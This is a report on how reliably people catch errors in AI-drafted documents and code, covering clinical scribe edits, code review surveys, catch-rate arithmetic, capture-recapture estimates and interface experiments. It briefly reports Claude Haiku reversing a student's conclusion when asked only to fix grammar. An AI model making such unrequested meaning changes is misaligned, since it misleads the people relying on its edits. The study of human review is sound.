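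The records don't show why a doctor left a note unedited. Some doctors will have read the draft and found it correct, and others may have signed it unread. About 68% of the rated drafts had no fault, and doctors left only 14.9% of notes unedited, so every unedited note may have been correct. But if doctors signed all 143 unedited notes without reading them, and faults were as common in these as in the rated drafts, about 46 would have contained a fault, and about eight a serious one.

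An edited note is just as hard to interpret. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words, the most of any specialty with data, yet they reported no faults in the 26 drafts they rated. They were probably adapting the notes to their own style. Doctors can also edit a draft and leave its worst error in place, as some did in the simulated replies to patients. Individual doctors changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, but neither a low nor a high figure shows how carefully a doctor read.

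The content of the edits is more informative than the amount. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. It divides the changes into 713 edited passages and codes what each one altered, using more than one code where necessary.

| What the edit altered | Share of edited passages |
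|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and other orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Choice of medical or everyday terms | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Most of the editing concerned clinical facts. In one example, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump", an impossible dose of an epilepsy drug that comes as tablets or liquid, to "Keppra 500 mg". Clinicians also changed "due to" to the less certain "likely due to". Researchers have found that medical text drifts the other way, towards certainty, when AI models paraphrase it repeatedly.

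That is encouraging, but Guo and colleagues sampled only notes with at least one edit, so their results don't cover drafts that clinicians signed unchanged. They also didn't check whether the final notes were correct. Many of the edits added details a specialist wanted, such as which finger was stiff, rather than correcting a mistake, so counting every edit as a caught error would overstate how many errors the clinicians caught.

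### What reviewers say about their own checking

Surveys can cover what the logs leave out, such as whether someone read a change before approving it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, published in November 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. Of those who answered the relevant question, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 27% said that they came across subtly incorrect code at least half the time.

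Developers who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived also compared that period with the one since. Only about 240 to 320 people answered each of these questions.

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| Review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
| I review less thoroughly than I want to | 47% | 19% |
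| I come across subtly incorrect code | 40% | 26% |

One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed only after merging the code. A count of quick reverts can miss errors like this if nobody spots them.

Interviewees described a worse situation than survey respondents did. They complained that authors and their AI agents kept repeating the same mistakes, but 32% of survey respondents said this had become less common, while 24% said it had become more common. Newman and colleagues chose most of the interviewees for having the heaviest review loads, but sent the survey to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. About 9% of that sample responded, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

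The developers' accounts of the volume of changes and depth of review fit the logs. They report larger changes, more pressure and shallower reading, and the other company's records show more silent approvals. Their accounts of subtly wrong code are harder to reconcile with that company's steady revert rate. Developers might now see more of these errors and still catch them before merging, or some errors might be merged without causing a revert.

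### Stricter in surveys than in the logs

Some reviewers say that AI has made them more careful. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed AI-written pull requests at least 20 times. Among respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Only 19.2% said they applied the same conditions to AI-written and human-written code before starting a review. Many described running AI-written code themselves or asking who would maintain it once it was merged.

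The survey also asked whether people would accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automatic tests. For a code reorganisation meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, 52.3% said they probably would if a person had written it, and 19.7% if an AI had. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and had slightly different wording.

For updates to documentation, the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. Two-thirds of these reviewers would therefore probably accept AI-written prose because tests passed, although such tests seldom check whether an explanation is true. People may reasonably think that a mistake in documentation does less harm than one in a program, but this wouldn't apply to a contract or a leaflet about drug doses, where the wording itself can cause harm.

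The strictness that people describe in surveys is hard to find in the logs. Rahman and colleagues recruited some of their respondents from the same collection of GitHub projects that Duma and Yu used. In those projects, people were no more likely to review AI-written code than human-written code, and regular reviewers approved more of the AI-written code over time. People may set stricter conditions before they open an AI-written pull request, then read it less closely once it meets them. Survey respondents may also be more conscientious than most, or may describe what they intend to do instead of what they do.

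People writing online give many explanations for shallow code review. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and filtered out those that weren't really about code review. They had an AI model label the claims in a random sample of 3,100 of the rest, then built a theory of cause and effect from the labels, largely by hand. A common explanation is that reviewers with a heavier load look less closely at each change and so miss more faults. One writer says of an overloaded engineer that "they're skimming, not reading". Others say that polished code makes reviewers less careful and that distrust of AI makes them more careful again.

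These posts offer opinions, and adding more of them wouldn't provide measurements. Some of the sources are trying to sell review software, and some may be AI-written. Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as something to test. It distinguishes depth, the attention a reviewer gives a change, from effectiveness, how well the review catches faults. Anyone testing the theory will need this distinction. Comment counts and self-reports are mostly evidence about depth.

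### Fatigue and missed errors

Doctors who use AI scribes tend to report that the tools reduce their workload. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 general practitioners in the United Kingdom in August 2025, of whom 141 used a scribe. Among the users, 70% said that it reduced their mental workload during consultations and 80% that it reduced the time they spent on notes. Much of the contrast with the developers' fatigue is probably due to who benefits. A scribe saves the doctor typing, whereas a developer who reviews a colleague's AI-written code has more to read while the colleague saves time.

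The doctors' lighter workload doesn't show how well they check. Of the users, 32% said they found errors often or always, and 14% judged the errors to have significant or critical implications. While 41% said they corrected nearly all their AI-drafted notes, 16% said they corrected a tenth of them or fewer. Rarely finding an error, like leaving a note unedited, may mean that the scribe is accurate or that the doctor is reading lightly. The users were also early adopters, who may be more forgiving of the tool than other doctors would be.

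Fatigue is a problem if it drives people out of a job or makes them dread a large part of it, but it is weak evidence about how many errors they miss. The developers in Baum's study hurried through their second long review but caught one hard type of error about as often as in the first. Most of the doctors in Biro's study thought the drafts were safe and still missed most of the errors.

None of these workplace studies measured a catch rate. To measure one, an organisation could add a few known errors to its normal queue of AI edits, much as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added scans to the ordinary work of a screening clinic. It would have to remove any of these errors that reviewers had approved before the document went into use. It would also need to run the test long enough to include busy weeks, when people are most likely to skim.

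## Calculating what a catch rate means for large edits and long edit histories

Simple arithmetic turns a catch rate into an estimate of how many errors remain in a document. If an edit makes N changes, a share e of them are wrong, and the reader catches a share c of the wrong ones, the expected number of missed errors is

N × e × (1 − c).

Take an edit with 200 changes, of which 2% are wrong, and a reader who catches 60% of the errors. The edit contains four errors on average, and the reader misses 1.6 of them. Each change has a 0.8% chance of being both wrong and missed (0.02 × 0.4), so the chance that at least one error gets through is

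1 − (1 − e(1 − c))^N = 1 − 0.992^200, or about 80%.

The inputs are illustrative, but a catch rate of 60% is close to the average for software inspections. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) quotes that average as 57%, from a literature review. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and had a 10% false alarm rate. At those rates, a reader of the 200 changes would miss 2.2 errors and reject nearly 20 correct changes.

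The table keeps the error rate at 2% and the catch rate at 60%. Its last column gives the catch rate a reader would need for a 95% chance of catching every error.

| Changes | Expected misses | Chance of at least one miss | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 15% | 87% |
| 200 | 1.6 | 80% | 98.7% |
| 2,000 | 16 | over 99.9% | 99.87% |

None of the experiments where people checked AI drafts found a catch rate near 98.7%. If a single missed error in a 200-change edit would be unacceptable, one person reading the diff is not enough.

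The formula for at least one miss assumes that errors occur independently, but AI errors often come in clusters. Suppose one document in ten contains 40 errors and the other nine contain none. The averages are still four errors and 1.6 misses per document, but only about 10% of documents now contain a missed error, and each of those contains about 16. The expected number of misses is safer to rely on than the 80% figure because it doesn't require errors to be independent.

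### When the reader runs out of time

These calculations use a 60% catch rate however long the edit is. Suppose instead that the reader has 100 minutes and needs 30 seconds per change to catch 60% of the errors, which is enough time for 200 changes. If there are 400 and the reader approves the second half unread, the reader misses 1.6 errors in the first half and all four in the second, or 5.6 in total.

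The reader could also speed up and look at everything. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a rule from search theory for this situation. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Catching 60% in 30 seconds implies a κ of about 33 seconds. At 15 seconds per change, the catch rate falls to 37%.

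| Changes | Errors | Missed if the reader stops after 200 | Missed if the reader speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 8 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 600 | 12 | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| 800 | 16 | 13.6 | 12.7 |

Either way, doubling the number of changes more than triples the number of missed errors, and quadrupling it multiplies them by about eight.

Speeding up works slightly better because, under this rule, the first few seconds spent on a change are the most productive. That isn't true for every kind of error. A reader who has to open a dosing table to verify a figure learns nothing in seven seconds, and would do better to check fewer changes thoroughly, starting with those where an error could do harm.

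Lijo tested the rule on AI reviewers that checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. The reviewers caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine. One lookup caught more than a ninth of the errors partly because the reviewers tended to pick the suspicious figure. The test used only 25 flawed briefs for each number of lookups, and people may search differently.

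How long a reader should spend depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Lijo's model, if a draft has a probability q of containing an error, the checking time with the lowest total cost is

V = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ / (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it).

Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes and counts a missed error as 600 minutes lost and a repair as 10, which makes q† about 0.85%. A draft that is wrong 10% of the time is worth about 12 minutes of checking, and one that is wrong 2% of the time is worth about 4. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking. In this model, a better AI saves the reader time but doesn't make the finished documents more accurate until its error rate drops below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

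This works only if the reader knows the error rate. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when 30% actually were, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate.

### Reading round by round or against the baseline

If a reader approves a wrong dose in round 3 of a long edit history, the diff for round 4 shows it as unchanged text, so someone who reads round by round has only one chance to see the error. A diff against the baseline would mark the dose again in every later round, but alongside all the other changes since then.

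An edit history with ten rounds of 20 changes each, again with 2% of changes wrong, contains four errors on average. For simplicity, assume that no passage changes twice and that the reader corrects every error they find. In the third column of the table, every error has a 60% chance of being caught at each reading. In the last column, half of the errors are easy, with a 90% chance, and half are hard, with a 30% chance, so the average is still 60%.

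| What the reader compares | Changes read | Errors left, all alike | Errors left, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version with the one before | 200 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The final version with the baseline | 200 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Both of the above | 400 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| Every version with the baseline | 1,100 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

The first two methods leave the same number of errors only if the reader catches as large a share of them when reviewing 200 changes at once as when reviewing 20 at a time. In Baum's experiment, code reviewers found an average of 59% of the errors in a small change and 35% in large ones. At a 35% catch rate, reviewing the long final diff would leave 2.6 errors instead of 1.6.

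Comparing every version with the baseline leaves the fewest errors but takes five and a half times as much reading. If a reader had time for only 20 changes per round and picked them at random from the growing baseline diff, about 2.4 errors would remain. That is more than if they read only the new changes, because every second look at an old change would take time away from a new one.

The last column shows why a second reading helps less than the simple formula suggests. The first reading removes most of the easy errors, so mainly hard ones remain for the second. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, calculated that when the catch rate averages 90% but varies from error to error, four readings can leave 22 times as many errors as the formula predicts for a constant 90% rate. Tierney gives the spread of the catch rates as 5 percentage points, but the parameters listed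 beside it correspond to about 10.

Comparing the first and last versions becomes more useful when rounds of editing overlap. If a model rewrites the same paragraph ten times, the ten diffs might contain 200 changes, while the first and last versions differ in only 40 places. The comparison also makes gradual shifts visible, such as medical text that sounds more certain as a model repeatedly paraphrases it.

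Reading round by round is better for checking whether the model followed instructions, because the reader still remembers what they asked for. By round 10, it may be hard to tell which of 200 changes anyone requested. For an important document, a sensible compromise is to read each round as it arrives, then compare the final version with the baseline once before anyone relies on it. If the reader then makes the final version the new baseline, later diffs against it won't show any errors it still contains.

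### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose measuring review inside AI companies by the share of planted flaws that go unnoticed. Suppose an office does the same with 20 planted errors and its readers find 13. The catch rate is 65%, but 20 is a small sample. With p = 0.65, n = 20 and z = 1.96, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

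[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

which runs from about 43% to 82%. For the edit with four errors, that means anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3 expected misses. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take around 350 planted errors.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Mills proposed this for computer programs in 1972, according to Briand, El Emam and colleagues in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. If the readers who found 13 of the 20 planted errors (65%) also found 26 real ones, and real errors are equally hard to find, there were about 26/0.65 = 40 real errors, and about 14 remain.

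Briand and colleagues also report the main objection, from Musa, that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If readers caught only 45% of the real errors, the total would be about 58, and 32 would remain.

In recent tests of AI reviewers, the catch rate depended heavily on the choice of errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so easy that the models quickly reached the top of the scale, and Litvak had to make a harder one, partly by deleting text. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), nearly every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. An office that plants only obvious mistakes will therefore measure a catch rate that is too high. It could instead plant copies of errors its AI editor has made, though it will know only about the ones somebody caught.

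### Two reviewers and the errors they share

Two people who read the same text separately can estimate the catch rate without planted errors. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The first reader found 6 of the second reader's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If that rate applies to all the errors, the first reader's 12 are 60% of the total, so the text has about 20.

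Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, set out the general argument. Let M be the unknown total and p and q the two catch rates. The readers should find about Mp and Mq errors separately and Mpq in common, if one reader's success with an error doesn't affect the other's. Writing A, B and C for the three counts,

M ≈ A × B / C = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the readers found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain. Biologists use the same method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many of the marked animals are in the next catch.

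With so few errors, the estimate depends heavily on chance. If the readers had caught five errors in common instead of six, the estimate would have been 24, and with seven it would have been 17. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that the method becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, but this offers little assurance for a document with about 20 errors.

Errors that neither reader can see are a bigger problem. Suppose the document also contained ten omissions of this kind. The counts would still be 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30. The readers would believe they had found 80% of the errors when they had found 53%.

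El-Emam and Laitenberger measured this effect in simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects. Two equally good inspectors each had a 45% chance of catching an easy defect and a 5% chance of catching a hard one. When all the defects were easy, the typical estimate was 3% too low. With 10 hard defects it was 33% too low, and with 20 it was 60% too low. The inspectors agree mostly on easy defects, which makes them look more thorough than they are. When all 30 were hard, no defect was caught by both inspectors in 924 of 1,000 runs, so the formula required dividing by zero. Chapman's variant, (A + 1)(B + 1)/(C + 1) − 1, avoids the division by zero but not the bias. It gives 19.4 for the example above.

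Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on real documents with known defects. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had read specifications for several systems, including a 17-page cash machine specification that contained 29 defects. The estimates were mostly too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%, but few offices will have four people read every AI edit.

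El-Emam and Laitenberger, who both worked on that study, were later less pessimistic about using two inspectors. A firm may only need to know whether its readers have caught enough defects to skip another reading, and a biased estimate can still give the right answer. Suppose the firm requires a catch rate of 57%, and its readers have found 20 of 30 defects, or 67%. If the firm estimates that there are 24 defects instead of 30, the rate looks like 83%, but the readers pass either way. In the simulations, Chapman's variant usually led to better decisions than never inspecting again, but those decisions were often right less than 70% of the time.

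Raising each estimate by the usual shortfall can reduce the bias, but a correction that worked for earlier typing errors could fail on later omissions. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, used a text with spelling and grammar mistakes, which makes it the closest of these studies to ordinary proofreading. It found that grouping the errors and applying a factor based on experience improved the estimates. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) identified theoretical limits to corrections based on past inspections, and its data confirmed them.

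Using AI models as the extra readers doesn't remove the problem. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Comparing the systems' findings could not have revealed these seven, which are known only because Litvak planted them.

### Checking a random sample

A third method is to take a random sample of the changes that readers have approved and check them again with much more care, for example by looking up every figure in its source. If the second check finds no errors among n changes, the true error rate p could still be above zero. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

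(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Doctors use this "rule of three" to estimate the risk of complications they haven't yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications in samples of more than 30. A sample of 60 changes with no errors therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 5% (3/60).

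Low error rates take a lot of checking to confirm. In the opening example, 0.8% of all changes were both wrong and missed. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that, someone would have to check about 375 changes and find no errors, but the document has only 200. Lijo calculates that an office would need 352 clean drafts before it could safely stop checking at the 0.85% threshold. Sampling is therefore more useful for a department's work over several months than for one document, if the AI model and the kind of work stay much the same.

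A sample of approved changes that contains errors can be used to estimate the catch rate. Suppose readers review 10,000 changes over several months and correctly reject 120. A careful check of 500 approved changes then finds four errors, or 0.8%, which implies about 79 errors among all 9,880 approved changes. The readers therefore caught about 120 of 199 errors, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.8% error rate is about 0.3% to 2%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 37% to 80%.

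That is no more precise than planting 20 errors, and it requires carefully checking 500 changes. But the errors are real and occur at their natural rate, so nobody has to guess what a realistic error looks like. The careful check will also miss some errors, which makes the readers' catch rate look too high. A sample of approved changes can't include sentences that the model should have changed but left alone. To find those, the office would have to sample whole passages and check them against the original instructions.

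## Experiments on how changes are shown to the reviewer

A firm that finds its readers catch only 60% of wrong changes could try presenting the changes differently before it hires more readers. Software can make wrong changes easier to see, or it can slow down approval, for instance by requiring the reader to give a reason. Most of the measured gains come from slowing approval, although this adds time to every edit, right or wrong, while a clearer display adds little or none.

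### Marking words instead of lines

A word-level diff marks only the words that differ, so it should prevent reviewers from missing a deleted "not", as can happen when a diff marks the whole of a long line as changed.

A word-by-word diff works less well when a model rewords a sentence thoroughly. The old and new sentences may still share words such as "the" and "of", so the diff shows many small deletions and insertions around them. Reading the two sentences whole would be easier. Marking fewer words may also help. *DxHF* (2025), a paper on helping people compare AI answers, cites an experiment by Joshi and Vogel in which limiting the number of highlighted words improved reading.

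The first of two experiments in *Beyond the Chat*, by Laban and colleagues, compared an ordinary chat window with InkSync, an editor that shows word-level diffs inside the document. People had five minutes to correct and personalise a sales email. They left an average of 12.8 mistakes and informal phrases when suggestions appeared only in the chat, and 11.6 when suggestions appeared in the document, a difference that could be due to chance. They edited faster with suggestions in the document and found them easier to use. The comparison is weak evidence about catching wrong suggestions because it combines two changes. People could see each edit in place, and they could also accept it with a click.

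### Moved text

An ordinary diff can't represent a move, because it matches words or lines only if they come in the same order in both versions. Suppose a model moves a 120-word paragraph from page 2 to page 5 and also changes 15 mg to 50 mg. The diff shows 120 deleted words on page 2 and 120 inserted words on page 5, with no marking to distinguish the changed dose from the 119 words that stayed the same.

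*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, lists moved text and paraphrases among the changes that string matching often fails to capture. Newer methods match passages by meaning, even if their wording differs. A display that matched the moved paragraph to its original could show one move and one changed number. It could also reveal a paragraph that the model cut from page 2 and never put back, since that paragraph would have no match.

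Matching by meaning can hide an error if the software pairs "often causes drowsiness" with "always causes drowsiness" and labels the change a paraphrase. Lan and colleagues favour this kind of matching because it helps identify why an author made an edit, but that doesn't establish that a reader will catch more wrong edits.

### Leaving out the formatting

A structural diff compares the parts of a document, such as headings, list items and table cells, instead of its raw text. If a model changes one dose in a 30-row plain-text table and also realigns the columns, a line diff marks all 30 rows because the spacing has changed. A structural diff marks only the cell with the new dose. This should prevent reviewers from missing errors hidden among formatting changes.

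Formatting can carry meaning. If a limit of 10³ bacteria loses its superscript, it becomes 103, and a diff that ignores formatting may not show the change. Listing formatting changes separately would be safer than hiding them.

Another option is to show the reader the operations instead of their results. *ECHO* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a slide editor that turns a request such as "recolor all titles to red" into a plan and changes nothing until the user approves it, so one decision covers every slide. In a study with 14 people, reported workload fell from 82.6 to 65.4 on a standard questionnaire, but workload doesn't measure how many errors people catch. Approving a plan is also safe only if the software does exactly what the plan lists, so ECHO restricts the model to a fixed set of operations. A model that rewrites the whole document could make changes that the plan doesn't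 list.

### Putting the dangerous changes first

Many programmers dislike the alphabetical order in which review tools list changed files. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman and colleagues summarise their earlier survey of 1,355 developers. Only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best, and about 64% were worried or unsure about whether it made them miss bugs. Rahman and colleagues suggest sorting files by risk, keeping related files together, and showing which files a reviewer hasn't opened, but they did not test these ideas.

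Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, which swapped the first and last files, each with a planted defect, gives a rough idea of how much sorting could help. There were two defects per person to find. With the discount defect first, 56 people found 58 of 112 (52%). With the shipping defect first, 50 people found 44 of 100 (44%), a difference that could be due to chance. Moving one file up also moves another down, so sorting helps only if the software can identify which changes most need the reader's attention.

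A tool could use the type of edit to guess which changes the reader needs to check. Lan and colleagues describe a common scheme that separates surface edits, such as grammar and formatting, from edits that change the meaning, such as adding information or correcting a fact. The tool could collapse the surface edits and show only the rest.

However, these schemes classify edits by what the editor was trying to do. When Claude Haiku was told to fix a student's grammar, it reversed the student's conclusion about self-driving cars. A tool that sorted edits by intention could group that reversal with the grammar fixes the reader skips. Sorting by content is probably safer, with any change to a number, a "not" or a word such as "must" shown first.

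Grouping related edits could also cut the number of decisions. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026) examines whether language models can identify which small neighbouring edits belong together. For code, Baum and colleagues found that reviewers caught more errors per hour when related pieces were next to each other, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. However, if one click accepts the whole group, reviewers can accept a wrong edit along with the good ones.

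### Highlighted but unread

All these displays work only if the reader looks at them. *TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an editor that shows the original text beside a marked-up version and waits for the user to confirm each AI suggestion. Twelve students used it to edit a 4,000-word article and write an 800-word essay, and did similar tasks in Google Docs with its Gemini assistant.

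The students liked being able to see the changes. They rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 in TreeWriter and 3.75 in Google Docs. One said the highlighting made editing faster and easier, and another, working in Google Docs, asked to use an external diff tool. But many said they often accepted TreeWriter's suggestions without looking closely.

Nobody planted errors in this study, so there is no way to know how many the students let through. TreeWriter differs from Google Docs in other ways, including its outline view, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the highlighting. Still, it is risky for people to feel in control while approving edits unread, because they may believe they have checked them.

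Eight researchers then used TreeWriter for two months to write a long review paper and two grant applications. One found it hard to tell AI-written passages from human-written ones in other people's sections. Tracked changes have the same weakness once someone accepts them.

### InkSync's warnings, searches and audit

InkSync records which text came from the model so that someone can check it later. In their second experiment, Laban and colleagues measured how much this record and two other kinds of help improved on a word-level diff. The experiment used GPT-4 in 2023, but the researchers made the model produce errors on purpose, so its results depend less on the model's quality than most results from that time.

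The 35 participants edited an invented travel agency's sales emails for trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia. The researchers chose places that Americans were unlikely to know well. They told the model to include subtle factual errors in its responses to every other request, so about half of its suggestions were wrong.

Each person did three tasks, always in the same order. First, they edited an email with only the diff to help them. Then they edited another email with a warning on every suggestion that added new information, and a button that offered ready-made web searches for checking it. Finally, they audited an email from one of the earlier tasks, with the AI's text highlighted.

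| Help available | Wrong edits kept out or flagged |
|---|---|
| Word-level diff only | 23.4% |
| Diff, warnings and searches | 43.5% |
| Diff, warnings and searches, then a separate audit | 73% |

The low figure in the top row shows how little a diff helps when the reader doesn't know the subject. The diff showed participants exactly which words the model's edit would add, but not whether the hotel or nature reserve in question existed. They accepted three-quarters of the wrong edits, even though wrong edits were as common as right ones.

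With warnings and searches, people kept out 43.5% of inaccurate edits, nearly double the share they kept out without that help. The paper's introduction describes this figure as a 44% reduction in the number of inaccurate edits accepted, but the share accepted fell from about 77% to 57%, a reduction of roughly a quarter.

Some of that improvement may come from practice. Everyone worked without help first, so they had already spent five minutes with an unreliable assistant by the second task. Giving half of them the tasks in the opposite order would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the help.

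The audit helped at least as much as the warnings. The increase from 43.5% to 73% means the audit caught about half of the errors the editor had missed. But the audited emails weren't typical, because the researchers chose ones with at least five accepted AI edits, some right and some wrong. Auditors also got credit for marking an error as incorrect, without having to fix it.

All the documents were short (100 to 400 words), and the errors were false additions. InkSync would protect less well against deletions. It warns about edits that add new information, and deleting a "not" may not trigger that warning. Its audit view highlights AI text that is in the document, so it can't show a deleted word.

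Each check took an average of 44 seconds, so checking 200 edits would take nearly two and a half hours. In the second task, participants started only about two checks for every six suggestions. At that rate, 200 edits would need 68 checks and about 50 minutes, but participants checking at that rate still accepted more than half of the wrong edits.

### Giving a reason for each decision

A simpler procedure is to make people explain themselves. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a data science course at an American university. Students wrote research proposals averaging 359 words, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each.

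Four of the eight suggestions were sound. The other four each had a deliberate flaw: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. The researchers randomly assigned students to two groups. Both groups accepted or rejected each suggestion, and one also wrote a brief reason for each decision. The main comparison covers 129 students.

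| | Accept or reject only | With a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Writing reasons raised students' catch rate from 35% to 59% without making them reject more of the good suggestions. If they had only become more suspicious, they should have rejected more good suggestions too. Their d′, a signal detection measure of how well people tell wrong items from right ones, rose from roughly 0.5 to 1.3. Acceptance fell for each of the four flawed suggestions, so the result doesn't depend on a single example.

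The students' reasons often had little substance. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", or repeated the benefits that the AI had promised. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion and counted as having caught all four, whether or not they had noticed anything wrong.

Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned a factual problem. More of them, 24, said it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of those gave no other reason. Some of those 18 might have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument. A procedure that makes people think harder can't give them the knowledge they need to recognise a fake, and Tao and colleagues worry that it will mostly help students who already know the subject.

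It is also unclear why writing reasons worked. Writing them took longer, and the extra time alone might have helped. Asking for a reason may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad, though that should also have led students to reject more of the sound ones. The activity was ungraded, and students might have written better reasons if it had counted toward their marks.

### Accepting everything at once

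Chatbots often list several suggestions and then offer to apply them all, and InkSync's chat panel has an "Accept All" button. Accepting a batch unread is then much easier than looking at each edit. Requiring a separate decision for each edit seems an obvious remedy.

Tao and colleagues let a third group of students accept all eight suggestions, reject all eight, or accept some. Of the 62 who finished, 20 (32%) accepted everything, almost the same share as in the group that had to decide on each suggestion separately. Tao and colleagues conclude that people think when they are asked for a reason, and that extra clicks don't have this effect.

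The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. A configuration error prevented students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion. Their initial choice is still valid, but the researchers couldn't compare how many flawed suggestions each group would have accepted. The groups were also small, at 62 and 65 students, so the result is consistent with separate decisions cutting wholesale acceptance by as much as 18 percentage points or raising it by as much as 15.

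Even so, nearly a third of the students who had to click eight times clicked "accept" every time, and half of those who did took less than a minute. A log of individual approvals is therefore poor evidence that reviewers considered each edit.

### A traffic light for doctors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a cue that takes almost no time to read. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written patient cases and optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically serious errors.

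One group of doctors saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average from three AI models of different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in graded the doctors' reasoning, and the second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small.

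The study scored doctors' reasoning when they were given diagnostic advice, not how many errors people catch in edited documents. The doctors also saw both cues together, so the benchmark figure might have helped as much as the traffic light. It would be easy to add a red light to a diff beside any change that other models flagged as doubtful. Reviewers could then spend most of their time on those changes.

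Readers might pay less attention to everything else, which would be dangerous if the lights were wrong. A programming experiment by Spadini and colleagues, described by Fregnan and colleagues, offers some reassurance. Reviewers saw a comment pointing out one bug, which reminded them to look for bugs of a kind they didn't usually check for and didn't make them overlook other kinds. But a green light, unlike a comment about a bug, signals that there is nothing to find. A traffic light based on the AI reviewers in Litvak's test would have shown green for the seven planted errors that all of those reviewers missed.

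### What the extra care costs

The written-reason experiment recorded how long people took, so we can estimate when requiring reasons is worth the extra effort. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for eight decisions was 121 seconds without reasons and 297 seconds with them, or about 15 and 37 seconds per suggestion. At those rates, reviewing 200 edits would take 50 minutes without reasons and just over two hours with them.

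If 2% of those edits are wrong, there are four errors. Raising the catch rate from 35% to 59% would catch about one more, for an extra 73 minutes of work. That could easily be worth it in a contract or a leaflet about drug doses. If 10% of the edits were wrong, the same 73 minutes would catch about five more errors.

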